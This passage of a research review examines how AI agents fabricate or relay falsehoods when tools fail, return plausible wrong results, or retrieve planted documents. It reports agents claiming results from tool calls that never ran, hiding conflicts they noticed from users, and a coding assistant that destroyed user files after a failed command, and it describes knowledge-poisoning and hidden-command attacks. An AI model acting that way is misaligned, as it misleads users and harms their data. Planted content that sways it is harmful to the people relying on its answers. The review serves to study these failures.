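Kaynar and colleagues separately counted how often agents repeated a call that returned partial or malformed data. Agents repeated it at most once in 554 of the 609 runs in which this fault occurred, and the researchers infer that these agents accepted the data. But only 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. In some of the others, the agent may have recognised the problem and gone straight to another source, which would have been more sensible than repeating a call that always returned the same damaged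 data. Agents repeated the call more than once in too few runs to show whether doing so helped.

Retrying can't fix a failure if the agent doesn't know what to change. In *SilentProbe*, models tried another search term in 11 of the 94 runs that ended without results, and none of those 11 runs recovered the right data. Some models looked for information security staff under "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the database accepted only "it". One model removed the filter and received 42,619,384 records. Reporting either that total or the zero from its filtered search as the answer would have been wrong.

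Other results fit silent ingestion better. Fabrication rose when Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from reasoning before they acted. Telling agents never to fabricate reduced fabrication overall, but not when the data was partial. An agent can't follow that instruction if it doesn't detect that anything is missing.

Even so, agents that recognise a problem may still give a wrong answer. Dip and colleagues had software check whether a database's counts were consistent with one another and warn the agent when they weren't. Agents still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. Their average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. These agents had noticed the problem and gave the number anyway, so this part of the failure wasn't silent. It looks more like the habit of guessing that Kalai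 and colleagues attribute to the way developers score models.

These results contrast with those of Sethi and colleagues. An error status prevented fabrication when the tool supplied no answer, but a warning often failed to prevent it when the tool also returned a plausible number. The experiments used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't directly show why the results differed. A direct test would give the same model the same plausible value with either a success status, a warning or an error status.

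### How much of the fabrication the faults caused

Kaynar and colleagues write that the type of fault governs how agents fail. In their analysis, fault type explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the choice of model explains 3.8%, so neither predicts much about an individual run. The particular task, combinations of task and model, and chance must account for much of the remaining variance.

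A large effect can explain only a small share of variance. If half of a set of runs had a 5% chance of fabrication and the other half had a 30% chance, the difference between the halves would explain only about 11% of the variance. A stronger objection is that almost all of the 6.1% comes from one fault. Partial data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, compared with an average of about 13.5% for the other eight faults, and this difference alone explains about 5.6% of the variance. The evidence supports a claim about partial data more than a general claim about types of fault.

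The study also gives no fabrication rate for runs without a fault, so input amplification is unknown. Llama 3.1 8B might have given many of the same wrong answers with working tools. The 19-point difference between partial data and a denial is a real effect of content, but a denial is also a fault, so runs with a denial can't serve as the baseline.

*SilentProbe* compares failed searches with working ones. When the search term was valid and the database returned real records, the models did not claim that no such people existed, so the failed searches caused essentially all of those false claims.

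Dip and colleagues measured a larger effect on a different outcome. They asked agents to count how many of the 400 records in a catalogue met two or three conditions. In the faulty version, the server mishandled the request, for example by ignoring a condition, and returned a plausible but wrong count with a success status.

| Agent | Correct, working server | Wrong, faulty server | Minimum increase in wrong answers |
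|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven open models | 84.9% | 74.0% | 59 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.6% | 89.4% | 88 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.1% | 62.3% | 55 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.7% | 59.0% | 44 points |

The last column treats every answer that wasn't correct on the working server as wrong. Some of these agents may have declined to answer, so the true increases could be larger. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate when the server worked and the most often wrong when it didn't. These figures measure an increase in wrong answers rather than in fabrication, because an agent that repeats a false count is relaying it.

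*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) also compared working and failing tools, but measured whether agents completed their tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks with working tools. When a tool returned an explicit error, it completed 49.0% if the error cleared after one call and 27.0% if the error was permanent. When a tool returned a well-formed but wrong result, such as a negative stock count, it completed 5.8% if the fault cleared after one call and 6.0% if the fault was permanent.

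When explicit tool errors were temporary and the prompt warned that tools might fail, Claude Sonnet 4.6 regained most of the performance it had lost to such errors, completing 75.5% of tasks. When tools temporarily returned wrong results instead, and the agent had to find the error itself, the same warning raised its success rate only to 27.8%. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in success with working tools, but only 5 points in the rate of recovery from failures.

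An agent that fails to complete a task hasn't necessarily fabricated anything, since it may have stopped and reported the problem. An agent can also complete a task by taking an action it had no basis for. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* examines airline customer-service tasks in which an agent must look something up before it changes a record. When the lookup failed, some attempts to recover completed the task, but only because the agent changed the record without the information needed to justify it. A test that checked only the final outcome would have counted those runs as successes.

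## Tools and documents that return plausible falsehoods

A tool can return a complete, well-formed answer that is wrong. Suppose a user asks who the German chancellor is, and every search result names Olaf Scholz, who has left office. An agent that answers "Olaf Scholz" misinforms the user, although it is accurately relaying its source rather than hallucinating in the strict sense.

Developers give models tools to supply facts they lack, so repeating a tool's answer is often sensible. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two measures. The adoption rate is how often false content in a tool result reaches the agent's final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions the model can answer correctly without the tool, usually meaning at least twice in three attempts. An agent that already knows who won a race, for example, has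 a reason to reject a search result that names someone else.

Even a high override rate doesn't prove that trust is misplaced, because a model can't be sure which of its own answers are correct. Suppose a search tool is right 95% of the time, a model's memory is right 55% of the time, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the tool is:

(0.95 × 0.45) / (0.95 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.05) ≈ 0.94

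Based on these figures alone, a model should accept the tool's answer whenever it differs from its own, which would give an override rate of 100%. The override rate is better evidence of overreliance when there are other reasons to doubt the tool's answer, such as an absurd result or a calculation the model can check.

### False results from three tools

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools, changing only the part of each result that affected the answer.

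The web search experiment used 418 factual questions. Agents wrote their own queries to a real search service, and another model rewrote the results to remove the true answer and support a false one. A plausible falsehood was a real value that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the correct one, such as Olaf Scholz. Searching again didn't help because the new results contained the same falsehood, though a second search on the real web might have found the true answer.

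The second tool was a sub-agent, a separate model that returns a summary of a document. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary. For example, they changed the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer architecture, to state that the Transformer uses convolution instead of attention.

The third tool ran code that the agent had written to solve an arithmetic problem. The researchers replaced each number o in the output with o′:

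o′ = s × o × r^d, where r = 1 + p/100

Here p sets the size of the error, d (+1 or −1) determines whether the number grows or shrinks, and s (+1 or −1) determines whether it keeps its sign. The value of p was between 1 and 100 for plausible errors and between 101 and 10,000 for larger ones.

The following table gives averages across the 14 models.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption of plausible falsehoods | Override by plausible falsehoods | Adoption of other falsehoods |
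|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (unrelated answer); 36.9% (invented or implausible value) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (false claim added to a correct summary) |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (larger error) |

No model resisted false results from all three tools. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of plausible errors from the code executor but 67.7% of those from search. Adoption rates for search errors ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4-nano.

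The average for the code executor understates how often agents accept an error that looks right, because half of the "plausible" errors reversed the sign. Agents adopted 56.3% of the errors that kept the sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it. The average also includes runs in which the agent never used the executor.

Some of the falsehoods in search results were absurd. The unrelated answers came from other questions, so a result might identify the German chancellor as "11". Agents adopted 12.6% of these answers. They adopted 36.9% of the values in the third category, which included fictitious names such as "Teslan Fengrave" and impossible dates such as the year 54543. An unfamiliar name is harder to rule out than a number, since it could belong to someone who took office after the model was trained. The 36.9% rate covers both names and dates, so it doesn't show how often agents accepted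 an impossible date.

Yang and colleagues gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. The models adopted plausible falsehoods 48.9–59.3% of the time and had override rates of 33.3–40.0%. The sample is too small to rank them. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate is 13.6% to 54.5%. Sonnet 5 also received the false value on only 60% of the questions, while Grok 4.6 received it on all of them. Across all 90 questions, Sonnet 5 gave the false answer about 36% of the time and Grok 4.6 about 49%.

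### When trust is hard to justify

When a model knew the answer, the possibility that its memory was out of date made little difference to whether it deferred to search. The override rate was 53.9% for facts that never change, 53.6% for those that change slowly and 56.1% for those that change fast. Overall adoption varied more, at 59.7%, 66.1% and 76.6% respectively. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several changed their answer to Albert II after reading false search results.

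Agents rejected false results more often when the calculation was easy. They adopted 13.0% of the false sums and 57.1% of the false logarithms. GPT-OSS-120B reported the false logarithm in every run, including on problems it could solve without the tool.

A faulty tool can make an agent perform worse than it would with no tool. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems by itself. With the faulty executor, it adopted the false result 60.4% of the time, so it answered at most 39.6% correctly. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) argues that studies should make this comparison because it distinguishes a less useful tool from a harmful one. The paper found that persistently misleading results can make agents perform worse than they do with no task evidence.

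The agents' instructions may partly explain why they accepted false output from the code executor. Their system prompt included "use the tool to solve the problem", so an agent that reported the tool's output was arguably following instructions. When Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false numbers in the user's message, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The models also had no executor in that condition, so the two conditions differed in more than the source of the numbers. With search, adoption was about the same whether the false text came from the tool (75.4%) or the user (77.4%), so an instruction to use the tool can't explain much of why agents accepted false search results.

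The study's highest override rate, 91.9%, is some of its weaker evidence of overreliance. It comes from a test in which agents answered multiple-choice questions about a long document that only the sub-agent had read. Without the sub-agent's report, models answered 40.3% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Many of the correct answers that the false report replaced were probably guesses based on the wording of the question. The report was the agents' only direct evidence about the document, and they had good reason to trust it.

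### Agents that find the right answer but report the wrong one

Yang and colleagues also examined the reasoning that models wrote before giving a false answer. They had full reasoning for two Qwen models, and the table covers runs in which these models adopted a plausible falsehood.

| Model and tool | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning mentions the correct value | Answer warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|
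| Qwen3-30B-Think, code executor | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, code executor | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think, search | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think, search | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0% |

These models often wrote down the right result of a calculation and then reported the executor's wrong one. This doesn't necessarily mean that they treated the right result as correct. The researchers counted any mention of the correct value, even if the model rejected it, and they counted remarks about rounding and formatting as conflicts. A model might reasonably rely on a working calculator over its own arithmetic.

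Failing to warn the user is harder to defend. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the search and code answers that adopted a falsehood included a warning, or 1.5% if Muse-Glimmer-30B is excluded. The required format was only a final line stating the answer, so the models could have put a warning above it. Dip and colleagues' agents likewise reported database counts that software had flagged as inconsistent, although some agents mentioned the flag.

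The GPT and Gemini models mentioned conflicts less often in most cases. It is unclear whether they noticed fewer problems, because their providers release only summaries of their reasoning and many runs had no readable summary.

In three open models, a simple classifier could also use the activations after the code executor's first result to separate true results from false ones almost perfectly, even though the agent had accepted both. The classifier may have relied on simple cues, such as an unexpected minus sign, so this doesn't establish that the models recognised the falsehood.

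### Two false results in one task

Errors from different tools can combine. In one test, agents had to find a literary fact using either search or a sub-agent, look up the number assigned to it in a table, and use that number in a calculation with a code executor. When both tools returned correct results, six models averaged 98.4% accuracy with search and 98.8% with the sub-agent. When both returned plausible falsehoods, the averages fell to 19.8% and 26.2%.

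With search, agents adopted the false fact 62.6% of the time and the false calculation 52.7% of the time. If these errors were independent, agents would avoid both in about 18% of runs (0.374 × 0.473). The same estimate with the sub-agent is 23%. Actual accuracy was close to these estimates but slightly higher, partly because some agents didn't receive both false results. There is no sign that accepting one falsehood made agents much more likely to accept the other.

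### Documents planted in a collection

Someone who wants an agent to adopt a falsehood doesn't need to control its tools. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes knowledge poisoning, in which an attacker adds malicious content to a collection before a system retrieves anything from it. The content stays there and can affect many later questions. For the attack to succeed, the system has to retrieve the document and the model has to believe it:

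P(false answer) = P(document retrieved) × P(falsehood adopted, given retrieval)

An attacker can also hide commands in the retrieved text. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested older models and found that commands placed in tool results to change the agent's output succeeded 7–37% of the time. A document with a planted falsehood needs no commands, so it can look like any other document.

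Early studies of false documents gave models a single passage and asked for a short answer. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. It compared each model's answer from memory with its answer after reading a document that gave either the correct value or an altered one. When a model's answer from memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%.

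Models were less likely to adopt larger errors. For example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine was 20 mg, and the correct answer was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg but kept its own answer when the document gave 300 mg. This gives some protection against absurd values, but an attacker can choose a value close to the truth. In Yang and colleagues' search results, newer models likewise adopted plausible falsehoods far more often than unrelated ones.

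Models were also less likely to adopt a document's answer when they were more confident in their own. For each 10-point increase in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. At that rate, a rise from zero to complete confidence would reduce adoption by only 10 to 45 points.

More recent experiments test agents that carry out their own research. *DRNoise* (2026) contains 100 tasks in which agents must work out the answer from several records. In one task, the agent must identify the supplier that had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record identifies this supplier, but the agent can find it by comparing certificates with delivery dates. The researchers then added one short trade review that named a different supplier as meeting both conditions, and left all the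 original records available.

The table gives averages over three runs. Its last column covers only the tasks that the agent solved without the planted document.

| Model | Correct without the planted document | Correct with it | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
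| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Adding one false document reduced accuracy by 66–88 points for the four models that usually solved the original tasks. Qwen3-32B lost only 7 points, mainly because it had solved so few of them. Since each task appears with and without the false document, these drops measure how much the document increases error, although the models are relaying a falsehood rather than inventing it.

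The planted document also made GPT-5.4 search less. Its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of runs in which it retrieved a complete set of records leading to the answer fell from 45% to 16%. It retrieved at least one relevant true record in every run, but often stopped before it had enough to check the planted claim. When the researchers gave it all the original records at once, it solved every task without the false document and 91% of them with it. Stopping too early therefore seems to be a large part of the problem, but in two of the three runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving records that refuted it.

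The design of *DRNoise* favours the falsehood because only the false document states an answer directly. When the researchers replaced one set of true records with a report that stated the correct answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document present rose from 12% to 63%. These rates are therefore most relevant to questions that no reliable source has answered directly.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write long reports. They counted a failure only if the report endorsed a specific false conclusion rather than just mentioning it. Across two agent frameworks, each with three models, no report endorsed the conclusion without a planted document, but 54.7% did with one. Adding more planted documents had little effect. The rate peaked at 61.0% with three and fell to 58.3% with five, so an attacker may gain little from planting many documents.

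Timing mattered much more. With the default of three documents, agents adopted the conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they received the documents before starting their research and 85.5% when they received them just before writing. Agents that encounter a falsehood early may later find other evidence that displaces it.

The apparent source of a document also affects how persuasive it is. Zhu, Li and colleagues found an adoption rate of 61.0% for documents presented as research papers and 37.5% for those presented as social media posts. *DRNoise* tested GPT-5.4 on tasks it could otherwise solve and found that it switched to the false answer on 54.3% of them when the source was a hedged, anonymous forum post and on 84.0% when it was a trade review. Presenting the claim as an official audit report made it no more persuasive than the trade review did, so an attacker may need only an ordinary-looking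 source.

Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. It was more sensitive to authority than the open systems, adopting the conclusion only 8% of the time when sources had low authority. However, the researchers had to supply the documents through its local-file interface, and the system may treat a user's files differently from web pages.

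Five models with search access, including the three that powered the open agents, had previously classified every planted document as misleading. This resembles the earlier results in which models recognised unsuitable images and made-up package names when asked about them directly. But the researchers revised or discarded documents until all five models rejected them, so the perfect detection rate does not show that the models can reliably detect misleading documents in general.

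### What models add to a false result

An agent that relays a false result may also fabricate details to support it, like the invented deposit in the bank example. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens after a false tool result, because the main experiments didn't measure it. In the search experiments, Yang and colleagues graded only the value given as the final answer. *DRNoise* compared the final answer with the true answer and the planted one, and Zhu, Li and colleagues looked for one false conclusion in each report. An agent could have invented supporting facts without affecting any of these scores.

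*ClashEval* provides weak evidence that false documents cause models to invent answers. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, an average of 14% of responses across the six models matched neither. When only the document was right, the average was 9%. In one case, GPT-4o's own answer to a question about a year was 1975, but it answered 1977 after reading a document that gave 1987. The evidence is weak because the two averages cover different questions and some of the unmatched responses may not have been inventions.

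There is clearer evidence that a model can invent support for a false statement in its prompt. In Omar and colleagues' medical cases, models elaborated on non-existent tests and diseases. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as true. In their examples, the trained model made up authorities to support a false statement and dismissed the truth as outdated. The original model rarely treated the statement as its own knowledge, and when it went along with a false one, it almost always identified the prompt as the source. The training used thousands of documents written as if false statements were true, so it may have taught the model to elaborate in this way. The result shows that a model can learn this behavior, but it doesn't show how ordinary agents respond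 to false search results.

A model might also invent its reasons for accepting a result. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of deception in language models, describes earlier experiments in which superficial features of the prompt determined a model's answer, but the model wrote an elaborate justification that didn't reflect their influence. An agent that adopts a planted answer could similarly claim to have weighed several sources when it hadn't. Testing for this would require comparing the agent's explanation with its search history.

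Models can also add fabricated claims to true results. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from a researcher's files but also made three unsupported claims about the research, including a false description of what a program did. The model stated these claims as confidently as the figures in the tables, and admitted making them up only after the researcher checked the source documents. This is a single case, but it shows that measuring how much false results increase fabrication would also require counting fabrications after true results.

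## Invented tool calls, and whether more reasoning prevents them

An agent can also fabricate before a tool has returned anything. It can invent the name of a tool or the value of an argument, or skip the call and report a result anyway.

Suppose a bank's agent has two tools, `get_balance(account_id)` and `list_payments(account_id, month)`, and a customer asks for the balance of account 2207. The agent should call `get_balance(account_id="2207")`. The table below shows four ways the agent could fail.

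| Failure | What the agent writes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool that doesn't exist | `fetch_summary(account_id="2207")` | The software returns an error |
| Choosing the wrong tool | `list_payments(account_id="2207", month="May")` | A list of payments comes back without a balance |
| Inventing an argument | `get_balance(account_id="2270")` | Another customer's balance comes back |
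| Claiming a call it never made | "I checked your account. The balance is $4,182.30." | No tool runs |

A made-up tool name is usually the least harmful invention, because the resulting error gives the agent a chance to correct it. An invented account number is harder to catch because the call is valid and the tool returns a real balance. The agent then reports that balance accurately, even though it had no basis for making the call. If an agent claims to have made a call that it didn't make, a customer can't tell from the answer, but anyone with the agent's log can see that no call took place.

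Damaged input can directly cause invented tool calls. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, cite a case in which a user mistyped "occera_information" as "occrra_information". The model copied the typo into the name of a non-existent tool, and the call crashed the software. But typos don't seem to be a major cause of failure overall. Across 21 models, typos and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5%, while a temporary error from the first tool call lowered it by roughly 30%.

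Missing documentation forces a model to guess how to use a tool. When Xiong and colleagues removed all tool descriptions, the task completion rates of nine models fell by 2.5 to 6.3 percentage points. The effect can be much larger. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) used software that gave models the names and descriptions of tools but not their arguments. Models wrote `duration` where the tool required `duration_minutes`, and some of them copied the placeholder `param` from the instructions. In a later run that listed the arguments, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

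### Recovering from a bad call

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether agents can recover from a faulty tool call. They took records of agents working on tasks, cut each one off partway, and added a faulty call as if the agent had just made it. They measured how many tasks the agent completed from that point, with and without the faulty call.

The study dates from June 2025 and used models that were already far from the frontier: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and two sizes each of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and InternLM2.5. The table gives the average loss in task completion, in percentage points.

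| Faulty call | Three GPT models | Six open models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 2 | 7 |
| Empty argument | 3 | 8 |
| Wrong argument name | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong argument value | 4 | 16 |

Xiong and colleagues report that most argument errors reduced success by over 12%, compared with less than 8% for a wrong tool. Their detailed results only partly support this. Argument errors lowered success by more than 12 percentage points in 8 of 27 combinations of model and error, all involving open models. A wrong argument value lowered GPT-4o's success by only 2.4 points. Wrong arguments did more harm than wrong tools on average, but the gap was small for the GPT models.

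Larger models recovered much better from empty arguments but only slightly better from wrong values. Between the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the loss fell from 5.3 points to 0.2 when an argument was empty, but only from 13.6 to 13.0 when it had a wrong value. The researchers infer that larger models follow the required format better but don't reason better. A simpler explanation may be that tools often reject an empty argument, so the agent can see what to fix, whereas a wrong value produces an ordinary-looking result.

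The researchers inserted the faulty calls themselves, so these figures don't show how often agents invent arguments. They also measure failed tasks, and an agent that failed a task may have reported the failure.

### The effect of one wrong argument

Gurram measured how a wrong argument in a tool call affects an agent's answer. The agents used simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. In one condition, software intercepted the agent's first call and replaced one important argument with a wrong but valid value, such as changing London to Manchester. The agent then received the weather for Manchester and continued. Gurram compared each of these runs with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model.

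The tools were simulators, so a program could work out the correct result for each task and check each agent's calls, arguments and the values in its answer against it. Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, the wrong argument raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where all the calls in the altered run were valid, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This second comparison is weaker causal evidence because it selects pairs by what happened after the change.

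Agents answered 286 tasks correctly in the unaltered run and wrongly in the altered one. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. Only 27 counted as fabrications, defined here as reporting results when no tool had run or claiming a change that never took effect. A wrong argument therefore led mainly to other errors, including relaying the results a tool returned.

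A test of resistance to bad tool results can favour a model that ignores its tools and makes up the answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini both seemed almost unaffected. Gemini's error rate rose by only 0.6 points, but it was already about 95% because the model rarely used its tools. It ran none in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually no argument to corrupt. GPT-4o-mini also often failed to make a valid call.

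The measured increase also depended heavily on the grading method. A panel of three language models graded the same 1,085 pairs and found an increase of only 2.5 points. The panel compared answers with stored references such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describe the task without giving the right temperature. When answers were graded by simple text matching against these references, the wrong argument appeared to reduce errors by 3.2 points. Gurram withdrew several conclusions from earlier versions of the study, which had relied on such graders.

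### Results from calls that never ran

Gurram also counted how often agents reported a tool's result when no tool had run. Across 13 models, the rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B. The true rates are probably higher, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged.

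The software was largely responsible. It was designed for a model to write a tool call, wait for the result and then write its answer, but nothing made the model stop after the call. Some models wrote the call and the final answer together. The software accepted the answer without running the call, so the answer contained the model's prediction of the tool's output. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model ran no tool.

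A model in this position requested the information but fabricated the result. A different interface can largely prevent the problem. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and 93.5% with the standard tool-calling interface. Simulating the tools seems to have mattered much less. In a separate test of four OpenAI models, fabrication rates were 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

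Corrupting an argument hardly affected how often agents fabricated. Gurram's counts, summed over seven models, give fabrication rates of about 16% in unaltered runs and 17% in runs with a corrupted argument, though the unaltered runs covered more tasks. The small difference makes sense, because a model that writes its answer before any tool has run can't be responding to a bad result.

### A folder that didn't exist

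An agent can also make a real call and then misread the result. In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was using Gemini CLI, a Google coding assistant that runs commands on the user's computer. Ars Technica, as quoted in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*, reported that the assistant destroyed files while trying to reorganise them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, the assistant's command to create a folder failed, but it continued as if the folder existed. It then ran commands to move the files there, which overwrote all but one of them.

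On Windows, moving a file into a folder that doesn't exist can instead rename the file to the folder's name. Each file would then overwrite the previous one, which would explain why only one remained.

The account depends on Gupta's own records. The only news report the database lists, WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), draws on an analysis Gupta published. The assistant's confession of "gross incompetence" adds little evidence, because a model can apologise convincingly for something it hasn't understood.

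The move commands in this case were real, but the folder did not exist. Listing the folder's contents before moving anything would have revealed the problem. The agent that sent Mark's password to Mike also acted on a change that had never happened.

### Training models to reason

Many models now write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before an answer or a tool call. Researchers disagree about whether this reduces fabrication.

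Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, argue that making models better at reasoning makes them invent more tool calls. They wrote questions that each require one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. In one test, the model had no tools, and the user asked it to use one by name. In the other, the model had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the honest response is to say that the necessary tool is unavailable.

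When asked to find a restaurant's address with a tool it didn't have, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reported that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". Another model judged the responses and counted a hallucination if a response used the missing tool, said the tool existed, or simply answered the question. The resulting rates therefore don't separate inventing a tool from claiming to have called one.

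The researchers ran four sets of experiments:

- They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason and call tools using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Hallucination rose as the model got better at the tasks.
- They trained the same model on school mathematics problems that involve no tools. Hallucination rose again.
- They compared ordinary models with versions trained on the output of a reasoning model, and compared Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off. The reasoning versions hallucinated more in every case.
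- They repeated the tool training without the reasoning step.

The table shows the results of the tool training with and without that step. The reward measures success on ordinary tool tasks.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination, no tools | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
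| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is associated mainly with reasoning, not with reinforcement learning in general. The difference is striking, but the reasoning model also learned much more about using tools, and its reward rose almost four times as much. If hallucination without tools rose in proportion to reward, the results for direct training would predict a rate of about 60% for the reasoning model. Learning to use tools might therefore explain some of the increase, but not all of it. The researchers could test this further by comparing hallucination at equal levels of reward, using the copies of the model they saved during training.

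A general decline in the ability to follow instructions doesn't explain the result. The reasoning model's scores on two tests of this ability fell only from 62.4% to 59.8% and from 60.8% to 59.4%. Its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6% to 23.5%.

The increases were much smaller in large models. Without tools, the hallucination rate was 3.7% for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 6.1% for the separately released thinking version. For Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, the rates were 1.0% and 4.4%. With an irrelevant tool, the rates were 23.3% and 30.7% for Qwen3-235B and 15.5% and 21.3% for Kimi K2. The thinking versions had higher rates in all four comparisons, but the jump to 90% comes from one small model under one type of training.

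The researchers also looked for a cause in the models' internal representations. After the mathematics training, the representations of tool questions had changed much more than those of mathematics questions. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity to the original model fell below 0.75 in some layers for tool questions but stayed above 0.9 for mathematics. But after the tool training, similarity for tool questions fell only to about 0.86, even though this model hallucinated on 90–100% of the test questions. The size of the change therefore doesn't seem to explain hallucination by itself.

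These experiments don't measure input amplification, because the necessary tool was missing from every question. They also cover only single calls, so they don't show what happens when an agent can learn from an error and try again.

### Letting models reason before they act

In studies of bad tool results, by contrast, reasoning seems to reduce fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues gave agents deliberately broken tools, then repeated the experiment without chain of thought. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs. It rose for all four agents and for every type of fault, including from 38% to 52% when a tool returned partial data.

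Reasoning barely changed the share of correct answers, which was 45.6% with reasoning and 45.5% without it. It did make agents more likely to admit that they had failed, raising the rate of honest failure from about 29% to 37.1%.

Yang and colleagues, who replaced correct tool results with plausible falsehoods, compared two sizes of Qwen3 with and without thinking.

| Model and tool | Adoption without thinking | Adoption with thinking | Override without thinking | Override with thinking |
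|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, search | 81.9% | 63.1% | 75.2% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, sub-agent | 42.2% | 32.5% | 21.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, code executor | 52.2% | 39.4% | 52.2% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, search | 75.7% | 57.7% | 66.4% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, sub-agent | 38.6% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, code executor | 37.9% | 19.2% | 34.0% | 17.0% |

Thinking lowered the adoption rate in all six comparisons. It lowered the override rate for search and code but slightly raised it for the sub-agent, which summarised documents the agent couldn't read. Reasoning may help most when a model has something to compare the result with, such as its own repeat of a calculation. Without a tool, thinking raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 65.6% to 87.6%.

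Reasoning is still far from a complete defence. Even with thinking, both models adopted more than half of the false search results, often after noting a conflict. Qwen3-30B also adopted very large calculation errors slightly more often with thinking (30.9%) than without it (26.8%).

### Whether the findings conflict

Training a model to reason is different from letting it reason when it answers. If x is the input, r is a passage of reasoning and θ stands for the model's parameters, the probability of an answer y is:

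P(y | x) = Σ P_θ(r | x) × P_θ(y | x, r), summed over all possible passages r

Training changes θ, so it can change how readily the model calls tools or admits failure, even in answers without a chain of thought. Turning reasoning on at run time adds r without changing θ, which gives the model a chance to write down that a table looks incomplete before it uses the numbers. Training could therefore make a model more likely to call tools, and the same model could still handle a bad result better when it reasons.

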